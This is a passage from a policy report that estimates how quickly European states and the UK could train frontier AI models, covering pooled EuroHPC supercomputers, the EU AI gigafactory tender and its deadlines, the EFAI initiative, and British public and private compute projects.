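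A one-gigawatt site with 1.2 million H100-equivalents could do the same run in two or three days, and in two weeks it could match a full year of the pooled machines. Pooling is therefore worthwhile only for what it can deliver before the new site opens. The five machines could produce a model years earlier if all or most of their time went to training it. If only a fifth of their time were available, one model would take almost a year, and frontier models would have improved by then.

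A pool could make some use of chips during their spare hours. Douillard and colleagues tested a training run in which extra groups of chips joined and left, as they might overnight. Using up to sixteen groups instead of four for half of the computing cut the training time to 62% of the original without harming the model. In conventional training, the same additions cut it only to 80%.

They also tested mixed hardware, training a 2-billion-parameter model on two generations of Google's own chips. The slowest groups were 18% behind the fastest even before the researchers added a further 10% variation. Waiting for every group at each merge wasted 16% of the time. Not waiting cut the average image score from 37.6 to 25.7. A short waiting period brought it back up to 37.0 and wasted no time.

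Europe's machines differ much more than that. JUPITER has about five times the capacity of Leonardo, LUMI uses AMD chips while the others use Nvidia's, and memory per accelerator ranges from 64 to 128 gigabytes. For security reasons, the computing nodes at many centres have no internet connection, so they could not exchange updates unless the operators changed their rules. The centres also differ in their policies, procedures and tools, including how users log in, according to ISC's *EuroHPC Federation Platform (EFP)* (2026), which describes a session on a project to connect the centres. EuroHPC is working on these differences, but a team in a hurry would have to resolve them machine by machine.

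A reader of EuroMesh, quoted on the news page frontpage, agreed the idea was possible in theory but pointed out that France and Germany could not even agree on how to build a fighter jet together.

### Who could give the order

No EU institution could assign all these machines to one project. Under the Treaty on European Union, national security remains the sole responsibility of each member state. Land, energy and building permits are mostly national matters too. The EU can fund research and buy machine time, but each government would have to decide whether to join a project to build a frontier model for national security.

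The nearest thing to an EU emergency power is Article 122 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets governments act by qualified majority, without a vote in the European Parliament, when the economy is in serious difficulty. They used it in 2025 to create €150 billion of defence loans about ten weeks after the Commission proposed them. Governments might be able to use Article 122 to fund a joint AI project, but it is much less clear that it would let the EU take over a national supercomputer.

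EuroHPC can already give machine time to a chosen project. In February 2026, the Commission and EuroHPC JU (2026) launched the Frontier AI Grand Challenge, a competition to fund one frontier model. Four months later, the Commission chose EUROPA, a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn, to build an open model with more than 400 billion parameters in all 24 official EU languages (European Commission, *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026).

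Four months is quick, but the prize is small. AI Central's *Sovereign Compute* reports that EUROPA gets up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's capacity for one year, which one source called the largest allocation ever offered to a European AI project. If EuroHPC's capacity is about 50,000 H100-equivalents, the prize is at most 1,250 of them, or roughly 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP over the year, about a sixth of what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs. Clubic's *24 langues, 400 milliards de paramètres* reports that Domyn also has 5,760 Nvidia Blackwell chips of its own. If each equals 2.5 H100s, those chips provide more than ten times the prize's computing power.

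### The Frontier AI Initiative

According to *Frontier AI initiative*, by the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG), France, Germany and the Commission planned a larger project for the first quarter of 2026, a European Frontier AI Initiative that would be the best-funded non-profit AI organisation in the world. By April 2026 the initiative had got as far as an online meeting of experts, for which the Commission invited applications in *Calling experts! European Expert Forum on Frontier AI*.

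On 2 December 2026, seven states launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the Commission's support. The Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026) lists them as Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland. The initiative's name, founders and non-profit form suggest that it grew out of the earlier plan. If so, it is more than a year late, since it will not start work until the second quarter of 2027.

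The French presidency puts the resources for the first phase of the EFAI laboratory at over €1 billion, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD and the German company Schwarz Digits, have promised €800 million over five years, partly as computing time and engineering help. The seven states launching the laboratory are also considering whether to contribute 100 million GPU-hours a year from public machines. A consortium of the states would hold the computing time and own the laboratory, which would hire researchers and choose projects. Other states could join.

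EFAI's yearly allowance could cover the roughly 70 million H100-hours needed for a 10^26 FLOP training run. Spread evenly over the year, the allowance equals about 11,400 H100s, which would finish the run in a little over eight months. But the states have not said which machines would supply the hours. An hour on an older chip, such as those in Leonardo, would provide much less computation, and EFAI would also have to find enough chips that it could use together.

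EFAI's founders plan to use the hours for work on models of the physical world, new training methods and tools for science. Super Express' *Powstanie europejskie laboratorium AI. Polska dołącza do technologicznej szarży* describes the laboratory's aim as going beyond today's large language models. Such research might prove useful eventually, but it would not give Europe a counterpart to Claude or GPT any sooner. A wider group of 19 EU states has similar priorities. According to Key4biz's *AI, 19 Paesi UE al lavoro su una nuova infrastruttura federata*, they want a shared network of AI services, mainly for industry, rather than simply to fund another language model.

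### A CERN or an Airbus for AI

Other proposals would put the machines and the researchers under one management. The usual model is CERN, the physics laboratory near Geneva, which has 25 member countries. CFG's *CERN for AI* proposes a body with frontier-scale computing, strong security, entrepreneurial leadership and several lines of research at once. CFG doesn't want the body to decide by consensus, which it blames for the troubles of earlier European ventures.

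CERN took about four years to produce a working machine, and Airbus took about five. Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953, and its first accelerator started up in 1957. France, West Germany and Britain agreed to develop the first Airbus airliner in 1967, Britain withdrew in 1969, and the plane first flew in 1972. An AI laboratory, however, could start work on rented or existing computers while its own were being built.

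An AI coalition might not survive the loss of a founding member, as Airbus did, because each member could be hard to replace. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht considers a group of democracies in which Europe provides money and industry, Britain and Canada provide researchers, and Norway hosts computing. Any member that left would take something the others lacked. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative is more optimistic and argues that a partnership of such countries could feasibly build frontier models.

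*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes instead that the United States lead a joint project with its allies, who would join partly to get advanced chips. European states would reach the frontier faster that way, but they could not use the resulting AI in ways the United States opposed.

### One state, a few, or the whole EU

A large state acting alone can decide fastest, because it needs only its own cabinet's agreement, but it soon runs short of computing power. With only its half of JUPITER's time, Germany would need eight months for a 10^26 run and would have few public chips left for anything else.

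A small coalition can pool most of the resources with far fewer governments having to agree. EFAI's seven members include the EU's three largest economies and host JUPITER, LUMI and Leonardo, which together have about two-thirds of the capacity of the five machines. Even so, the members have needed a year or more to agree on a laboratory, and it does not yet have a director.

The whole EU has the most money and could add Spain's machine, but adding it would shorten the run only slightly, and 27 governments would have to agree on who hosts, who pays and who gets to use the model. EU-wide bodies have moved quickly when they were giving away a small share of existing capacity, as in the Grand Challenge. Nothing suggests they could move as fast if every national laboratory had to stop its other work.

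The quickest arrangement is probably for two or three states with large machines to start together and let others join later. A coalition can also include Britain, Norway or Switzerland without waiting for the EU to admit them to its programmes.

### One party or many in an agreement

Europe's breakout time could depend heavily on whether an agreement limiting AI treats the EU as one party or as 27. Suppose each party may keep 10,000 H100-equivalents outside international monitoring. If the EU is one party, it could complete a 10^26 run with its allowance in about 290 days. If each member state is a party, together they may keep 270,000, and by pooling them they could finish in about 12 days. Seven members pooling their allowances would need about 46 days.

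Negotiators could avoid this by giving the EU a single allowance to divide among its members, much as the Kyoto Protocol on climate change let EU states share an emissions target. Enforcing it would require knowing where the chips are, even though goods cross the EU's internal borders without customs checks. Nuclear inspections offer a partial model. The EU's members without nuclear weapons share one agreement with the IAEA, and Euratom, the European nuclear community, also sends its own inspectors. A single allowance would also give each member a reason to watch the others, since one state's secret cluster could put all 27 in breach.

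Counting the members separately makes it clearer who is responsible for a violation, and one state could leave the agreement while the others stayed in. But that state would still be in the single market and could buy chips from its neighbours unless they imposed controls.

Low-communication training makes a joint violation harder to detect from outside. In the example above, merging every 100 steps uses an average of 6.4 gigabits a second, which would not stand out on a busy research network. Several smaller sites also attract less attention than one enormous site. But involving more people makes the violation easier to discover, because seven governments and their laboratories would have to keep the secret for months, and any one of them could reveal it.

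## What will the EU's AI gigafactories add, and when?

The EU's AI gigafactories are unlikely to add much computing power before the second half of 2028. EuroHPC has not awarded any contracts, and bidding for the larger sites stays open until 30 December 2026. If all seven planned sites open at their minimum sizes, they will start with a total of 220,000 H100-equivalents, and a later expansion would bring that to 600,000. Colossus 2 in Memphis already has 1.1 million. The EU has not yet secured its share of the money for the expansion.

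### From five sites to seven

Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the gigafactories in February 2025 as part of InvestAI, an EU drive to raise money for AI. The Commission wanted a €20 billion fund and soon settled on up to five sites, each with about 100,000 of the latest chips. It then invited companies and governments to express interest without obligation. By June 2025 it had 76 replies proposing 60 sites in 16 member states. The respondents expected to buy at least three million GPUs in total, according to a Commission statement carried by BeBeez.

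The Commission first aimed to open the gigafactory competition at the end of 2025, then in February 2026 or later. EuroHPC launched it on 30 July 2026, six months after EU governments changed EuroHPC's founding regulation to allow it. By then the plan was for up to seven sites, with up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. According to *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*, in the Czech business daily e15, the €10 billion is half the support the Commission originally planned.

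Most of the €10 billion is still a forecast. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed only about €1 billion, which member states have to match. The rest depends on the EU budget for 2028 to 2034, which governments and the European Parliament have not yet agreed on.

### Two sizes of site

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) divide the competition into four medium-sized projects and three large ones. Each project has two phases.

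| | Medium sites (Lot 1) | Large sites (Lot 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | 4 | 3 |
| EU money per project, phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU money per project, phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
| Minimum H100-equivalents per project, phase 1 | 25,000 | 40,000 |
| Minimum H100-equivalents per project after phase 2 | 75,000 | 100,000 |
| Minimum for all projects, phase 1 | 100,000 | 120,000 |
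| Minimum for all projects after phase 2 | 300,000 | 300,000 |

National governments must at least match the EU's contribution to each project. The EU would pay €1 billion in the first phase and up to €4 billion in the second, so matching would bring the total to €10 billion.

These minimums come from the July documents and may have changed. On 19 November, Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which would push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive models.

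The tender's minimums are smaller than they look. In 2025 the Commission spoke of 100,000 of the latest chips per site, but the tender counts in equivalents of the H100, a chip from 2022. EuroHPC counts each chip in Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, as 7.26 H100-equivalents, so a large gigafactory could meet its final minimum with fewer than 14,000 of them.

EuroHPC's scale also favors new chips. It combines a chip's speed in seven number formats, from 32 bits down to 4, with 22.5% of the weight on 4-bit formats. The H100 has no built-in support for 4-bit calculation, which developers use mainly to run finished models. Nvidia's GB200 scores 3.44 on this scale but does the work of only about 2.5 H100s in ordinary training. A site that scored 100,000 using GB200s would therefore train models about as fast as 73,000 H100s.

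EuroHPC gives bidders extra points for exceeding the minimum size, up to 100,000 H100-equivalents at a medium site and 200,000 at a large one. If every winner built to those limits, the seven sites would have a million H100-equivalents in total. But size makes up only an eighth of the final score, while the quality of the proposal makes up half.

The electricity requirements also suggest larger sites. After the second phase, a medium site should have at least 120 megawatts for its computing and supporting equipment, and a large one 150 megawatts, unless the bidder can justify less. At about 2.1 kilowatts per GB200, 150 megawatts would run about 70,000 chips, which EuroHPC would count as more than 200,000 H100-equivalents, over twice the minimum.

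### Public customers and private builders

Public bodies will not pay to build the gigafactories. They will buy computing time from them, as follows:

1. EuroHPC ranks the bids and signs a contract of about six and a half years with each winning consortium.
2. The consortium raises the money, builds the site and installs the first chips within 18 months.
3. After a technical audit, the EU and national governments start paying for an agreed amount of computing time. They make regular payments for five years.
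4. If the next EU budget provides the money, they sign further contracts, and the consortium has up to 12 months to expand the site.

The EU can pay at most 17% of what the consortium spends on computing equipment. With the national contribution, public money normally covers up to 34%. Computing equipment includes chips, storage, networking, racks, their cooling and essential software, but not the building, land, staff or electricity. The public share of a project's whole cost will therefore be well below 34%. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill*, which summarises a report by the portal Reporter, makes this wider point correctly, but it is wrong that public money covers only the AI chips.

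To receive the full €200 million from the EU in the first phase, a large site would have to spend about €1.18 billion on equipment (200 million / 0.17). The EU and the host government would then together pay it about €80 million a year. Investors would have to cover the €1.18 billion and the cost of the building before the first payment arrived. According to EuroHPC's June 2026 slides, published on gov.pl, consortia receive public funding for each phase only after EuroHPC has accepted it.

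Under the same rule, a site of minimum size would probably not receive the full amount. A medium site needs about €590 million of equipment to receive €100 million from the EU. It could reach 25,000 H100-equivalents with about 5,500 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. To reach €590 million, each chip, with its share of the other equipment, would have to cost about €107,000, far more than such systems have usually cost.

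The EU would pay its full €5 billion only if the consortia spent about €29 billion on equipment across the whole programme. So unless the winners build well beyond the minimums, the public contribution falls well short of €10 billion.

Investors also bear the risk that the second phase never gets its money. Their bids must contain a binding plan to reach 75,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, while the public commitment to that phase is only indicative. The price of computing time in the second phase would also follow the market:

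new price = 0.8 × original price × change in inflation index × change in cloud rental prices + 0.2 × original price

If cloud companies halved their prices for comparable chips and the inflation index stayed the same, the gigafactory's price would fall by 40%. Its owners would still be repaying the loans for the first chips.

### The bidders

When the competition opened, eighteen member states had signed the agreement to buy computing time together, including France, Germany, Italy, Poland and Spain, according to the EU's Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. Austria and the Netherlands had not signed, although groups from both countries had expressed interest in 2025. Their absence matters because EuroHPC cannot select a site unless its host country has firmly committed money for the first phase.

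Telecoms companies are prominent in several bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists the main groups as of November, and El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* lists the members of the Spanish consortium.

| Bidder | Members | Position |
|---|---|---|
| AION | Orange, Iliad and others | Preparing a bid |
| Spanish consortium | Spanish and Catalan governments, Santander, ACS, Telefónica, Multiverse Computing | Seeking a large site |
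| AIGF Northern | Telia, Nokia, Nscale, Verda, Skeleton Technologies | Planning linked sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden |
| Portuguese bid | Led by the state development bank | Seeking a large site and discussing a joint bid with Spain |
| České Radiokomunikace | Czech company with European partners | Already building a data centre near Prague |
| Deutsche Telekom | Partners not settled | Undecided, and would build in Bavaria |
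| Hochtief | Two partners reported to have left | Uncertain |

In July, Rhein-Zeitung's *EU startet Milliardenprojekt für sieben KI-Gigafactories* (2026) also named Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the retail group that owns Lidl, as a contender.

The Nordic and Baltic proposal is the closest to the distributed training that Andersson Lipcsey and Negele recommend. EuroHPC allows a consortium to combine sites in several countries if one of them reaches at least 75,000 H100-equivalents. The Nordic and Baltic consortium wants several sites to draw on more sources of clean electricity and depend less on any one location.

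Companies from Britain (such as Nscale), Norway and Switzerland may join a bid, but the sites must be in the EU, and an EU-controlled company or public body must lead each consortium.

### A year of moving deadlines

EuroHPC originally set a deadline of 12 November 2026 for all bids. On 22 October, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that none had arrived and that the deadline was now 3 December. The lack of bids three weeks before the original deadline is weak evidence of trouble because companies tend to submit large bids at the last moment, but the later extensions are stronger evidence.

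On 5 November EuroHPC moved the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains that member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures and commit the money. On 25 November it moved the deadline for large sites to 30 December to give bidders more time to prepare.

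Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, called the first delay very regrettable, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). She explained that projects worth billions require several countries and companies to work together.

In early December the German newspaper Handelsblatt, citing three insiders, reported that Vodafone and the cloud provider Ionos had left the consortium that the construction company Hochtief was assembling. All three companies declined to comment, according to Presse Augsburg's *Bericht* on the story. If the report is true, Hochtief has only a few weeks to replace its telecoms and cloud partners.

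Preparations have continued elsewhere. On 26 November the Portuguese government declared the country's bid to be of national strategic interest, which guarantees a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes if Portugal wins. That would be enough for a site well above the 150-megawatt minimum.

### Will anyone rent the chips?

The main objection to the gigafactories is that they may not have enough customers. The policy researchers Julia Hess and Felix Sieker raised it in October 2025, well before the tender. They argued that the EU should work out who would use the sites before deciding what to build. By November 2026 some of the likely bidders were making similar complaints. Industry experts told Reporter that very few European companies want to rent computing power to train their own models.

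Deutsche Telekom's chief executive, Tim Höttges, said in November that the company had originally expected public bodies to fill 30% to 35% of a gigafactory. *Ausverkauft* reports that he now expects 10% to 15% at most, because the public contribution applies only to the computing equipment. He said his investors could not finance the project on those terms, and that neither the location nor the electricity supply was the limiting factor.

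Höttges also complained that operators must keep 60% of their capacity free for the public sector, which would leave expensive chips idle. The 60% figure in the July specifications is instead the share of publicly bought time at a large site that goes to tools for building and training models. The other 40% goes to ready-made AI services.

The experts who spoke to Reporter objected to a requirement to divide computing power equally between training and use, when customers currently want about 30% for training and 70% for use. This complaint may stem from similar confusion, because the equal split in the July specifications applies only to the time that public bodies buy at medium sites. EuroHPC can adjust that split by up to ten percentage points in the first contract and more freely in later ones. A gigafactory can sell the rest of its capacity for whatever its customers want.

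Deutsche Telekom's experience shows some demand exists. Its AI data centre in Munich opened in February 2026 and had sold out by November. Its customers include Siemens and Daimler Truck, and developers are training a German language model called Soofi there. The company is doubling the number of high-performance chips. Board member Ferri Abolhassan said he could easily fill six or seven more floors, but that finding customers takes a lot of sales work.

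The Munich site will use 20 megawatts after its expansion, while a large gigafactory would have at least 150. A company that has sold all the capacity at Munich may reasonably doubt that it can fill a site more than seven times as large. Höttges also has a reason to sound doubtful while he can still hope for better terms.

The Commission's answer to the demand problem is to buy computing time. EuroHPC describes public bodies as an anchor customer whose guaranteed payments reduce investors' risk. The specifications also allow consortia to sign up large commercial customers, including American hyperscalers, especially in the first phase. Those customers' part of the site could be exempt from most of the sovereignty rules, but the operator would still have to screen their users.

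Renting chips to Microsoft or Amazon for years may help a gigafactory cover its costs, but those chips would add nothing to the compute Europe controls. A half-empty gigafactory would suit a government that needed compute quickly, because it could buy the unused computing time without displacing other customers. But few investors will build a site they expect to be half empty.

### When they could open

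The Commission expects EuroHPC to choose the winners in early 2027 and construction to begin the same year. Agence Europe reports that each site should start operating within 18 months of its contract being signed. If EuroHPC signs contracts for the large sites at the end of March 2027, only three months after the bids close, they would have to open by the end of September 2028. If it signs at the end of June, the deadline would be the end of December 2028. The medium sites will probably follow a few months later, since bidding for them closes five weeks after bidding for the large sites.

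A consortium may promise an earlier date. České Radiokomunikace is building its data centre whether or not it wins, so it could need less time than a company that hasn't started building. Virkkunen said this autumn that she expected the projects to start in about a year, which fits the beginning of construction better than the opening of a finished site.

The second phase cannot receive EU money before 2028. EU institutions first have to adopt the new budget, set up a successor to EuroHPC and approve the spending. The consortium then has up to a year to expand. Full-sized gigafactories are therefore unlikely before 2029, and 2030 is quite possible.

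xAI built the first part of Colossus, with 100,000 H100s, in about four months in 2024, inside an existing factory building. A large gigafactory's final minimum is the same size on EuroHPC's scale. More than four years will have passed since von der Leyen's announcement if one reaches that size in the middle of 2029. Most of the difference comes before construction, while governments agree on rules and money and companies look for partners.

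### What the sites could train

The table shows how long training runs would take if they used the whole capacity at 40% of peak speed. The larger run, 2 × 10^27 FLOP, is the size the largest runs would reach by the end of 2028 if they grew 4.5-fold a year from 10^26 FLOP today.

| Capacity | H100-equivalents | 10^26 FLOP | 2 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| One large site, phase 1 | 40,000 | 10 weeks | 4 years |
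| One large site after phase 2 | 100,000 | 4 weeks | 19 months |
| All seven sites, phase 1 | 220,000 | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| All seven sites after phase 2 | 600,000 | 5 days | 3 months |
| Colossus 2 today | 1,112,000 | 3 days | 7 weeks |

The training times for the gigafactories are optimistic because they are based on counting EuroHPC's units as ordinary H100s. With GB200 chips, the runs would take almost 40% longer. The times in the rows for seven sites also depend on every project succeeding and on distributed training working well at this scale.

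A single large site could therefore train a model the size of most 2026 Claude models soon after opening. That would be an improvement on JUPITER's four months, but the site would be training a 2026-sized model in 2028.

A government could not simply take over the site either. If public bodies buy 10% to 15% of a large site's time, as Höttges expects, they get the equivalent of the full machine for five to eight weeks a year. In the first phase, that is half to three-quarters of what a 10^26 training run needs. The EU and national governments share this time, and part of it is set aside for ready-made services. They may ask for their time in one block to train a large model, but the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it that way, and the two sides must agree on the timing.

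The gigafactories would still be easier for European governments to use than most existing data centres in Europe. EU-controlled companies will lead them, staff in the EU will run the essential systems, and a public body must approve major changes of ownership. In an emergency, a government would deal with a company under its own jurisdiction and with staff it could reach.

The same features would make it hard to break an agreement in secret at these sites. The public body will monitor what kinds of users have access, EuroHPC will know how many chips each site has, and commercial customers would notice if they lost their computing time for weeks.

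## How far do the United Kingdom's compute programmes go?

The UK's public machines are too small to train a frontier model quickly. Isambard-AI, the largest, would take almost 18 months to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP. The government wants twenty times as much public AI computing by 2030, but more than half the budget for its next big AI machine is for specialised chips that run finished models. Private companies announced much larger sites in 2025, but by late 2026 one flagship project was on hold and another had lost its main customer.

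### The public machines

The government adopted the AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and promised to expand public AI computing twentyfold by 2030. The *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), set out how the government would spend up to £2 billion. Over £1 billion is for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of supercomputers that British researchers, small companies and public bodies can use for free. Up to £750 million is for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

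The UK's public AI capacity rose from about 2 to 21 "AI exaFLOPS" between 2024 and 2025, and the target for 2030 is 420. Almost all of the increase came from Isambard-AI, which opened at the University of Bristol in July 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia GH200 chips. Work began in late 2023 with no data centre or operating team, according to the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *How we built the UK's sovereign AI supercomputing stack*, so the project took less than two years. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) puts Isambard-AI's power draw at roughly 5 megawatts. A large EU gigafactory would need about thirty times as much.

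Cambridge already had Dawn, a smaller machine from 2023 with Intel chips. In January 2026 the government promised to increase Cambridge's capacity sixfold by the spring, for £36 million. The new machine, Zenith, opened in June with AMD's MI355X chips, but its builders did not disclose the full specification, according to ServerNews' *В Кембриджском университете запущен AMD-суперкомпьютер Zenith*. Cambridge will also operate Sunrise, a £45 million machine that the UK Atomic Energy Authority owns and intends for fusion research.

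As of July 2025, DSIT planned to open the Edinburgh supercomputer in 2027. It will replace ARCHER2, the current national machine, and run scientific simulations as well as AI.

In June 2026 the government announced another £750 million supercomputer, this time for AIRR. DSIT's *Expression of Interest* (2026) shows that the department was still looking for a site in late July. The department wants a first phase of up to 10 megawatts running by early 2028 and a total of 20 to 30 megawatts by the 2029–30 financial year. About £400 million of the budget is for chips specialised in running models. The other £350 million has to cover conventional chips, the data centre and its infrastructure. Even if the machine used all 30 megawatts for Nvidia's GB200 chips, it would have the computing power of only about 36,000 H100s.

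### What is an AI exaFLOPS?

An exaFLOPS is 10^18 operations a second. DSIT says a billion people with calculators would need 665 years to match what AIRR's 21 AI exaFLOPS can do in one second. The comparison doesn't specify how long the numbers are, which matters because chips calculate much faster with short numbers than with long ones.

Isambard-AI's figure matches the top speed of its chips on 8-bit numbers with "sparsity", a shortcut that lets a chip skip half of the multiplications when enough of the values are zero:

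5,448 chips × 3.96 × 10^15 operations a second ≈ 21.6 × 10^18

The Top500 list, the usual ranking of supercomputers, instead measures performance on a test with 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations often need.

| Measure | Isambard-AI, in exaFLOPS |
|---|---|
| 64-bit, Top500 test | 0.2 |
| 16-bit, theoretical peak | 5.4 |
| 16-bit, at 40% of peak | 2.2 |
| 8-bit with sparsity, theoretical peak | 21.6 |

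The AI figure is about a hundred times the Top500 result for the same machine. It also overstates training speed, because developers rarely train large models with sparsity. At the usual 40% of the 16-bit peak, a run of 10^26 FLOP would take

10^26 / (2.2 × 10^18) ≈ 4.6 × 10^7 seconds, or about 530 days

Training with 8-bit numbers could cut this to about nine months.

Other public machines would help a little. If Sunrise's builders count exaFLOPS in the same way, its 6.76 AI exaFLOPS equal about 1,700 H100s, and Zenith probably adds slightly fewer. That would give the UK around 9,000 H100-equivalents in public AI machines, enough for a 10^26 FLOP training run in about a year if a team could make Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips work together.

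The 2030 target of 420 AI exaFLOPS is ambiguous for the same reason. Measured the way Isambard-AI is, it equals about 106,000 H100s, which could complete a 10^26-operation training run in four weeks. But newer chips can also use 4-bit numbers, and a GB200's peak speed in that format, with sparsity, is about 20 × 10^15 operations a second. The target could therefore be met with 21,000 GB200s, which would train models only about as fast as 52,000 H100s. DSIT's roadmap doesn't specify a number format, so the government could meet its target with half the training capacity.

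### What private companies have built

Most British AI computing will be private. DSIT forecast in 2025 that the UK would need at least 6 gigawatts of AI-capable data centres by 2030, three times what it had. The government's main policy is the AI growth zone, an area where it helps developers get planning permission and electricity. Each major site should be able to supply at least 500 megawatts by 2030, and one should exceed a gigawatt.

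The UK had five AI Growth Zones by January 2026, in Oxfordshire, North Wales, South Wales, North East England and Lanarkshire. In its progress report, *AI Opportunities Action Plan: One Year On* (2026), the government credited them with £28.2 billion of investment. Most of that is commitments to build over several years.

American companies made their largest commitments in September 2025, when the UK and the United States signed a technology agreement during President Trump's state visit. Microsoft promised £22 billion of the accompanying £31 billion package, and Google promised £5 billion. Two projects announced that week would have given Britain large numbers of new chips.

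The first was Stargate UK, a partnership between OpenAI, Nvidia and Nscale, a British company that builds and runs AI data centres. OpenAI said it would "explore" using up to 8,000 GPUs in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later. In April 2026 it paused the project, citing energy costs and regulation. Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* reported no construction and no planning application for new capacity at Cobalt Park near Newcastle, the only site the partners had named. OpenAI told City AM that it would go ahead when conditions were right (*OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation*).

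The second was Nscale's data centre at Loughton, north-east of London. Nscale was to own the site and rent Microsoft 50 megawatts of computing, with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips, from early 2027. The chips would have equalled at least 57,000 H100s, more than six times the capacity of all the public machines combined, and could have completed a 10^26 run in about seven weeks. But the local grid operator could not supply enough power until the 2030s. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, as Patrizio (2026) reported in *Microsoft exits UK AI data center project over electricity delays*. The site was still a scaffolding yard in March, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's UK Data Centre Exit Puts Spotlight on Power Shortages*. Nscale says it remains committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

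| Project | Owner or operator | Size | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, Bristol | University of Bristol | 5,448 GH200s, 5 megawatts | Running since July 2025 |
| Zenith, Cambridge | University of Cambridge | Not disclosed | Opened June 2026 |
| Sunrise, Culham | UK Atomic Energy Authority | 1.4 megawatts | Under construction in June 2026 |
| National supercomputer | University of Edinburgh | Up to £750 million | Planned for 2027 |
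| New AIRR machine | Host not chosen by July 2026 | 20–30 megawatts | First phase planned for early 2028 |
| Loughton | Nscale | 23,040 GB300s, 50 megawatts | No grid power until the 2030s; Microsoft has left |
| Stargate UK | Nscale, with OpenAI as customer | 8,000 to 31,000 GPUs | Paused April 2026 |
| Lanarkshire growth zone | CoreWeave, an American cloud company | 500 megawatts | Under development |

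A 1-gigawatt data centre in North Lincolnshire also has planning approval, according to Computer Weekly's *UK Atomic Energy Authority readies fusion simulation AI supercomputer*. If it or the Lanarkshire site opens at full size, the UK will host far more chips than the public programme could buy, though the government would not own them.

### The Sovereign AI Unit and a British model

Through the Sovereign AI Unit, the government is trying to create British AI companies instead of only hosting foreign ones. The unit has up to £500 million and works like a venture capital fund, buying shares in start-ups. It also gets visa decisions for their recruits within a working day and offers each company up to a million GPU-hours on public supercomputers. In April 2026, DSIT's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing* announced the unit's first companies.

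A million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI provide about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly a seventieth of what a 10^26 FLOP training run needs. Within three months, start-ups had applied for more than 67 million GPU-hours, according to Sovereign AI's *We're DOUBLING Compute Access for the UK's Most Ambitious AI Startups* (2026). That is more than Isambard-AI can provide in a year and nearly enough for one 10^26 FLOP run. The unit responded by doubling the compute it offers, but it still has to divide a small machine among many companies.

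The unit has continued to operate since Keir Starmer, whose government created it, left office as prime minister. In November 2026 it invested in Fractile, a British company that designs AI chips (Cabinet Office, *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*, 2026).

Cosine, a London firm, is one of the companies using the unit's computing time. It is training a model called Lumen Sovereign from scratch. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) reports that all training will take place on Isambard-AI and that Cosine aims to have the model ready by the end of 2026. The model's intended uses include cybersecurity and checks for money laundering. Vodafone Business has joined the companies helping to set the requirements.

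Lumen Sovereign is probably the project that Woodward and Rogoyski describe as a national open-weight model. Cosine plans to let customers run it on their own computers, including ones with no internet connection. That doesn't necessarily mean the public will be able to download it, and Tech.eu's report doesn't mention open weights.

Lumen Sovereign is unlikely to be a frontier model. Even with all of Isambard-AI from June to December, Cosine could use only about 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP. With a standard grant of a million GPU-hours, it would have about a third of the computing that Scher and colleagues estimate for DeepSeek-R1, a model from early 2025. Still, training any large model from scratch would give a British team experience with data, failures and long runs, and a government would need that experience for a larger project.

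### The AI Security Institute

The government has its own technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. AISI received £240 million in the 2025 spending review. By January 2026 it had over 100 technical staff, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and had tested 30 frontier models. It also has a reserved share of AIRR's computing time.

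Some developers give AISI more access than ordinary customers get. In July 2026, AISI and its American counterpart compared the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, with those of leading closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the testers ran the American models without system-level safeguards to measure their full capabilities.

The AI Security Institute's tests of companies' models would help a British project judge how far behind it was and which abilities to work on. But developers don't have to hand over a model's parameters, training data or code for it to be tested, and they can withdraw access. The institute's staff were hired mainly to evaluate models, so the government would still have to recruit people with recent experience of large training runs.

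### Could the UK use Google DeepMind?

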